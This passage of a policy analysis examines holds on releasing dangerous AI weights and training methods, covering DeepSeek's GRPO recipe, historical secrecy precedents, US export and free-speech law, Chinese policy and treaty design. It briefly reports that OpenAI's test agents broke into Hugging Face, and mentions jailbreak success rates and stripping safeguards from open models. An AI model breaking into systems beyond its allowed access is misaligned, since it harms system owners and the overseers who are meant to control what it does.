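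A hold may also never end. The June letter to Anthropic had no expiry date, and the November chip rule has none either. Even with a deadline, an official who lets a hold lapse may be blamed if someone misuses the model, while few people will notice the research that an extension prevented. The pressure to extend is stronger for open weights because the official can't reverse a decision to let the hold lapse. Automatic expiry partly addresses this because the authority must act to continue the hold. It would be safer still to let someone other than the authority, such as a judge, decide on any restriction beyond the first extension.

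A deployment hold also leaves the developer free to use the model internally. OpenAI was using an unreleased model this way when its test agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer could use the model to build its successor during the hold, while outside researchers and smaller rivals had no access to it.

Existing rules on internal use are limited. Under SB 53, large developers send California's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the controls cover training as well as deployment. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies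 agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027. Neither arrangement lets an official stop an internal test. A compute hold could stop one if it covered running the model as well as training it. However, a developer that owns its data centres would have to carry out the order itself, and inspectors would need access to its machines to confirm that it had.

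## Restricting research papers, code and training methods

While its weights were on hold, the invented company Alder could still have published a paper explaining how it trained the model, because the holds described so far apply only to models. A rival with only the paper would still have to build its own model. How hard that would be depends mostly on what the rival already has.

### What DeepSeek's recipe gave other developers

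In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Ten weeks later DeepSeek offered a preview of a similar model. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper describing the training. OpenAI's secrecy had held for about four months, or perhaps less if DeepSeek was already working on the idea.

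The core of the recipe is short:

1. The model writes several answers to a question that a computer can mark, such as a maths problem with a known result or a program that has to pass tests.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The developer compares each score with the rest of the group, using (score − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

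Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four right ones score 1 while the other 12 score 0. Subtracting the average score (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek reported that training of this kind raised an early version of R1 from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the AIME, a difficult US school maths competition.

DeepSeek had already published the scoring method, called GRPO, in a February 2024 paper about a small maths model. An authority that wanted to prevent its publication would have had to recognise its importance eleven months before R1 appeared.

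Other groups tried the recipe within days. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley applied it to a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For under $30 of computing, a model with three billion parameters learned to try combinations and check its own work, while one with half a billion just guessed. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used 8,000 maths problems to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test from 52 to 77 per cent.

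Both groups started from open-weight Qwen models, which probably explains much of their success. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with random scores. Its results still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the scores were correct. Random scores did little for models from other developers. Qwen's weights apparently contained much of the skill already, and almost any training of this kind brought it out.

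The paper also left out know-how, and DeepSeek did not release its training code or data. When engineers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 30 per cent on the AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent with a model of the same kind. The engineers worked out several improvements and reached 50 per cent. The missing details had delayed a strong team by less than two months, and they became public too when the team published everything, including code and data, in March 2025.

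None of these projects rebuilt the full-size R1. That requires a base model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train by DeepSeek's account. The reasoning stage took another 147,000, about 5 per cent as many. A data centre with 750 comparable chips, roughly the limit in the November 2026 chip rule, could complete that stage in about eight days. The recipe and a competent team are therefore nearly all a group needs if it already has a good base model. Otherwise, most of the computing still lies ahead.

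The recipe also works better for some dangerous capabilities than for others. A developer can use it to improve a model's hacking skills because a computer can check whether an attack on a test machine worked. Checking a biological protocol usually takes a laboratory, which makes automatic scoring much harder.

### Three earlier attempts to hold back knowledge

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even if a private citizen works them out. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication that March. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized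 country build one sooner.

The order stayed in force for six months. Meanwhile, a researcher found detailed official reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article came out in November.

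A court can evidently block a publication in advance, at least when Congress has passed a law covering that kind of information. But the order became useless as soon as someone else published, and by suing, the government had revealed that Morland was roughly right. Any country using the article would still have needed an ordinary nuclear bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb, and that requirement was a much stronger barrier than secrecy.

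The encryption controls of the 1990s lasted longer. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student who wanted to put his encryption program online, would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence, as SAN recounts. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions on publishing unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Regulators then loosened the rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

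The encryption export controls were also easy to avoid by printing the code. The State Department let people export a textbook containing encryption code freely but refused to let them export a disk with the same code. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as books, sent them to Europe and scanned the pages back into working software.

Companies had more to lose, and many sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad. This probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. But the controls stopped law-abiding companies from using a method that anyone could read about, and their customers were still exposed years after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the old export-grade encryption.

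Researchers and journals mostly cooperated with efforts to restrict the H5N1 bird flu papers. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals delayed publication, and flu researchers paused such work.

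The plan for partial publication then failed. Officials could not find a workable way to pass the missing details to scientists who needed them, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The board reversed its advice in March, unanimously for a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier applied under protest for the Dutch export licence he needed before publishing, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

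The hold delayed publication by about six months, and the US government used part of that time to write a policy on reviewing such research earlier. The hold was possible because only two laboratories had the results, two journals controlled publication and the US government had funded the work. AI researchers often post their own papers online before any editor has read them, so an authority would have no similar opportunity to ask for a delay.

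### The exclusion for published material

US export law mostly avoids these disputes by not controlling published information. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it and share it without restriction, for instance from a library, an open conference or a website. The section also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to a journal with the intention of making it public. A neighbouring section excludes "fundamental research" from the controls, provided the researchers are free to publish their results.

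Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally fall outside both exclusions. If an order to hold a paper took away its authors' freedom to publish, their draft might also lose the exclusions' protection. Showing it to a foreign colleague in the next office could then require a licence if the export list covered the subject.

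Commerce wrote the exclusion into its own regulations and can narrow it, as it has for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun rule is the closest precedent for weights because it covers a file that is ready to run but not general discussion of the design. The precedent is discouraging on speed, though. When the first printable pistol appeared online in 2013, people downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, before the government had them taken down.

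Sanctions law would be harder to use than export regulations. Harvard Law Review notes that the emergency powers statute behind US sanctions bars restrictions on "informational materials", and that the export regulations have no such bar.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the exclusion when it wrote its January 2025 control on the weights of closed models, class 4E091. BIS said the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks, which left room to change the policy later. The class covered only weights, so a developer could have published its whole training method while keeping its model under licence.

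The class stayed in the regulations for 22 months. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that contained the class, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the announcement only began the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed the process in November 2026 with its chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which "formally rescinds" the old regulations. Holland & Knight confirm that this removed 4E091 and a related provision on foreign-made items. An authority that wanted to list weights after that would have to write a new entry.

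### Free speech for papers and for weights

A research paper has the stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Progressive* is a rare case in which a judge allowed such an order, and it concerned hydrogen bombs and a specific statute. The government would have a much weaker case for blocking publication of an AI training method that also improves maths tutoring.

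Source code is similar to a research paper in that programmers read it, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects it for that reason. But code also runs on computers, and courts have allowed restrictions aimed at what it does. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech.

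Model weights are further from ordinary speech than papers or readable code. Nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation, and most people who download weights do so to run the model. SAN reports that Rozenshtein distinguishes weights from the research and readable code behind them. But researchers also study weights to find out how models work, and publishing them lets others check results. No court has decided whether weights count as speech.

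In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should have First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out what such protections require in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to keep the ban, it must go to court itself and carry the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly.

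A hold on weights could meet these conditions. The 30-day limit in the Alder example would be a start, but the authority would also have to take the case to a judge instead of just publishing its reasons. The temporary drug order is a poor model because the law excludes judicial review, and the June letter to Anthropic is a poor one because it has no end date. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the court faulted the encryption rules for the same kind of defect, since they gave officials very wide discretion and included too few procedural safeguards.

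These protections would slow the authority somewhat, but I expect few other drawbacks. A system with a deadline and review by a judge is more likely to survive a legal challenge if a court later decides that weights are speech.

The argument against licensing is that it causes delays even when the procedure is good. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this already affects AI companies that test models for biological dangers. Many of the best experts are foreign, so companies may need a licence to share controlled information with them. Getting one can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing in weeks. They may therefore leave out the foreign experts, test less or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

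Bloomfield and colleagues don't measure how many tests companies have dropped, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also think the controls have a benefit, because a company that might be liable for what its model tells foreigners has a reason to test it carefully. They propose exemptions for approved testers and licences that last several years. Both would help large laboratories with lawyers more than graduate students who want to post code.

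### Which methods a provisional restriction could cover

An emergency order could not practically restrict general training methods like GRPO, because an order broad enough to cover their variants would also cover ordinary research. Screening papers for these methods would also delay many harmless papers. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would hold over 200 papers from that conference alone, many of which would already be online.

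The United States has a narrow, provisional restriction on disclosing methods. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret for a year if publication might harm national security. The office can renew the order, and the inventor can claim compensation. Several thousand orders are in force. This works because the inventor has brought an unpublished method to the government, so it would not cover a researcher who posts a training method without applying for a patent.

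Governments can also set conditions on work they pay for. For example, a funder could require a short review before researchers publish work on training models to design viruses. Scientists would know the terms before they started, which is fairer than stopping a finished paper. Some would take their work elsewhere, though.

The best candidates for restriction are specific details that add a lot of danger and little understanding, such as a dataset of corrected laboratory procedures for a dangerous virus or working code that exploits an unrepaired flaw. Software researchers already hold back such code voluntarily, often for about 90 days, while the software's maker writes a fix. A short compulsory hold could cover the few who refuse, if the authority learned of the planned release in time and had a court's approval. It would do little against someone determined to publish anonymously.

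A 2025 paper in *Science* shows how such a hold can work without an order. The research team had used AI tools to redesign toxins so that DNA synthesis companies' screening software no longer recognised them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The paper explained the problem openly, while a biosecurity organisation kept the most sensitive data and code and gave them to researchers it had checked. The H5N1 board had wanted roughly this arrangement but could not set it up.

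Under this approach, outsiders without approval can't fully check the results, and the organisation has to judge who counts as a legitimate researcher. A licence requirement could have caused more difficulty. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the team behind the paper worked at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so its members might have needed permission to discuss the flaw with each other before they could repair it.

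## Releases by developers and states outside the agreement

Every hold described so far binds only people the authority can reach. If a company in another country publishes the weights of a comparable model, anyone can download them, including people in the country that ordered the hold. This is less of a problem for drug control, because every dose from a country outside a drug treaty has to be made and smuggled in.

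### Why one release is enough

If ten countries each make a tenth of the world's supply of a drug and nine of them ban it, supply falls by up to 90 per cent, at least until the tenth country builds more laboratories. But if ten developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous skill and only one does, anyone with suitable hardware can use that skill, much as if all ten had published.

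Binding the nine can still gain time. Suppose each developer outside the agreement would take two years on average to publish such a model, with a chance of publishing that stays constant over time, as in Commey's model of substitution. If these developers act independently, the average wait for the first release is two years divided by the number of such developers.

| Developers outside the agreement | Average wait for the first release |
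|---|---|
| 6 | 4 months |
| 3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 1 | 2 years |

Binding three of the six outsiders delays release by only four months, while binding one of the last two delays it by a year. In the drug example, each new member removes the same amount, a tenth of supply. The figures are only illustrative because real developers watch and copy each other, but an agreement on weights gains most from the last few members to join.

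Those members have to include every developer near the frontier, but not every state. Most countries have no company that could train such a model. Those countries would mainly have to refuse to host any developer trying to escape the rules. Companies do move between countries. ChinaTalk reports that Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities still forced the companies to reverse the deal. A country with large data centres would matter more than the size of its AI industry suggests, because a foreign developer could train a model there.

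The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea left. Such a treaty can withstand these exceptions better than an agreement on AI capabilities that spread on release, because a country that builds its own bomb does not give one to everyone else.

The agreement would also need more members over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a US pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These estimates are for a halt to advanced AI development, but a hold on weights would face the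 same problem.

### Who could release such a model

In late 2026, the developers with the most capable models were less likely than some others to publish their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn money by selling hosted access to their best models, so a leak or theft is probably a greater danger than a deliberate release.

The most likely publishers are the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their models trail the leading hosted models by months, and The Decoder noted in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind on hacking tests. Amazon also has a capable open-weight model. According to Dawn, the French company Mistral is largely alone among Western companies in championing open models. If companies slightly further behind are included, such as Baidu, MiniMax and Xiaomi, an agreement might need to bind about a dozen developers, nearly all in the United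 States and China.

These companies' plans can change quickly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only as a hosted service, probably for business reasons, but resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If it publishes their weights, far fewer people will be able to run them than can run K3, though large companies and governments will still be able to.

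### China's policy on open weights

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content their models produce, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures contain no separate procedure for deciding whether a model's weights are too dangerous to publish. They commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

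President Xi Jinping took the same position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released K3. He called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also asked for greater awareness of risk and better measures against losing control of AI. Webster concludes that Beijing supports open models but has not decided what limits to set on them.

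Webster reasons that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, and so must have found the risk acceptable. Its decision not to intervene could also mean that officials had not examined the risk closely. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests, or a demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen, is more likely to change policy. Even then, officials might require developers to filter training data instead of banning publication.

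Chinese officials may also feel they can wait. US models are more advanced, so extraordinary dangers will probably appear in them first, and officials could then block a similar Chinese release. This would work only if the danger came to light before a Chinese developer released its model, and if US companies disclosed it.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a clearer direction. They expected developers to release basic models freely and put frontier models through a security review, while the most sensitive models stayed in China. Both analyses appeared in August, two months before the commerce ministry proposed its export controls on AI.

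The draft of 16 October fits the tiers only partly. It covers 23 AI technologies, of which it would ban the export of six and require a licence for 17. Under the licensing part, a model's weights count as restricted technology if any one of these applies:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

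ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four, including K3, had exceeded the second. A developer could stay below two trillion by designing a slightly smaller model, though that model might still fall under the vague third test.

A model restricted under China's draft export-control catalogue could still be easy to publish. Open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could basically export as soon as they filed, according to the Ministry of Commerce's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public. They also would not cover access to a hosted model, which makes the draft almost the reverse of the June order against Anthropic.

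The ban on exporting some technologies comes closer to a rule on dangerous weights. It covers AI that generates malicious code above certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. But it is unclear whether a general model that happens to be good at hacking would be covered. The controls were still a draft on 20 November, when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described their scope as unsettled.

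The interim registration duty, by contrast, has applied since the day of the announcement and has no fixed end date. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that the duty covers licensing a model's weights to someone abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

Six days after the announcement, a state-media account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration therefore notifies officials before a release and gives them a chance to object. The speed suggests that officials did not use the process for lengthy safety tests.

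ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for public technology also gives a company with a model above the thresholds a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final.

### What the United States has done about Chinese open models

The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-November 2026. Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that policymakers had discussed restrictions and that Chinese developers feared them. Officials had already raised the possibility of banning particular models and sanctioning Moonshot.

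Some narrower restrictions exist. In early 2025, Texas barred DeepSeek from state government devices. The ban protects government data but does not limit who else can download the model.

The US federal government has mostly tested Chinese open models and warned about them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts that in 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for US models. This difference matters to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less to an attacker, who can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model.

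In September 2026 the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation of US models by Chinese firms. Stopping distillation would slow the next Chinese model, and the November rule on renting chips abroad might too. Singh cites an estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. But neither measure lets US officials delay the publication of a finished Chinese model.

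Critics of restricting releases want the United States to compete instead. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that limiting US open-weight releases would not slow China and would send the world's developers to Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models.

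The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting leading US companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk tests. A release could be put on hold at the testing stage. But the plan works commercially only if models safe enough to publish are also good enough to beat Chinese ones, and the institute concedes that the range of such models may be narrow.

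### How a treaty's emergency listing would have to change

The UN's 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs already lets a commission of member states control a substance provisionally while the World Health Organization is still assessing it. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances gives countries 180 days before a new listing takes full effect. During that time, a country can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls.

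These procedures suit a hazard that spreads through shipments. For model weights, a vote held after the hazard appears comes too late, and a single country that opts out can supply all the others. Even if no country opted out, 180 days is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty with a much faster procedure. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. The United States and China would form its first Executive Council, and a Director-General would run its technical body.

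Article III provides a form of emergency listing. It lets the Director-General change certain limits "immediately in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them, and either country can veto approval.

The clause covers only computing thresholds for training, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. It does not let the Director-General stop a developer from publishing a finished model. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also focuses on limiting development. A treaty would need a separate clause to govern the publication of models below the limits.

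That clause would have to impose a standing duty. Member states would promise that their developers would test any model above an agreed threshold and wait for the results before publishing the weights. A result above the danger level would start the hold without a vote. The members would already have agreed on the rule, so they could use the hold to decide what to do about that model.

How the hold ends is harder to settle. If it lapses unless both countries approve an extension, as Article III provides for other changes, China could end the hold on a Chinese model by vetoing the extension, and the United States could do the same for an American one. If it continues until both agree to lift it, either could block the other's models for commercial reasons. A possible compromise would let either country alone extend a hold once, for 30 days, if it shares test results that support the extension.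 Any longer restriction would need approval from both countries.

The clause would have to bar opting out and also address withdrawal. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state leave on 90 days' notice. A state could use such a right to free its developers from a hold, so under a treaty on weights, any hold that began before the state gave notice should stay in force until the hold expires.

Models that are already public need a different rule, because a duty to delay release cannot apply to them. Exempting them completely would encourage developers to publish before the treaty took effect. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by applying the duty from the day of signature, as China did when it made registration compulsory before finishing its catalogue.

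The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 calculations and require monitoring from 10^22. A user could train K3 on some 16 billion tokens before monitoring began. Retraining it on as much biology text as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used would take about 2 per cent of that. The limit would therefore do almost nothing to stop someone from removing safeguards or adding dangerous knowledge.

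The draft's limit on chips would do more, because it would prohibit anyone outside a monitored facility from keeping more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and K3's weights take up about 1,400. Anyone running K3 entirely in fast memory would therefore have to use a monitored facility, while a user with fewer chips would have to load parts of it from disk, which is slow. The limit would not stop people from running smaller models elsewhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments need controls on use as well as training, and that controls on use would be more invasive.

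The draft is severe towards states that refuse to join. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would restrict chip exports to other countries, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects. These measures could deter or delay a release but could only punish one that had already happened, so an outside developer that was ready to publish would have the stronger position. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

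### Shared danger and competition

Countries have a reason to cooperate because published weights also reach their enemies. A criminal who downloads a Chinese model can use it against Chinese hospitals and power stations. The Chinese commerce ministry makes this argument in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, where its spokesperson warns that malicious-code technology in the hands of non-state actors could threaten "the shared security of humanity". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted in Dawn, expects that China won't want models as capable as Mythos to be open if they prove risky.

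The two countries' interests probably overlap most in biology, since an engineered virus would not stay in one country. China's October draft would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, so Beijing already accepts an outright prohibition in that field. The two governments could also enforce a hold on most of the important developers, if both were willing to use their powers.

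Competition gives each government reasons to let its companies publish. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) write in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that China's motives include prestige, influence and undermining the revenue of US companies that sell closed models. Open releases also help Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. A treaty limited to open weights would restrict China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely on publishing and the leading US companies mostly don't. Chinese negotiators could reasonably see it as protection for Anthropic and OpenAI, and might demand limits on hosted models or easier access to chips in return.

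A simple calculation shows when competition wins. Let g be what a country gains if its developer publishes a model, L the harm that the country itself would suffer once such a model is public, and p the chance that somebody else publishes a comparable one during the hold. If the country publishes, its result is g − L. If it holds back, it still suffers the harm with probability p, so its expected result is −pL. Holding back is better when:

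p < 1 − g/L

If the harm is five times the gain, the country should hold back as long as the chance that someone else will release the capability is below 80 per cent. That limit falls to 33 per cent if the harm is only one and a half times the gain. If the gain is larger than the harm, the country should publish whatever others do. The calculation includes only the country's own interests and assumes that a later release by someone else would be equally harmful, so it leaves out any benefit from delay.

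Under these assumptions, a government that fears a model may still allow its release because it expects someone else to publish anyway. Bringing more developers into the agreement lowers the probability of that, p, and can change the government's decision. Competition is harder to overcome for hacking capabilities than for biological ones, because governments want hacking capabilities for themselves and many companies need capable models for defence.

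Each government would also need to see that the other was holding back. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. The two countries could begin by telling each other which open-weight models were awaiting publication and which danger tests they had passed. China's registration system could supply some of that information, but the United States would first have to include open-weight models in its own pre-release review.
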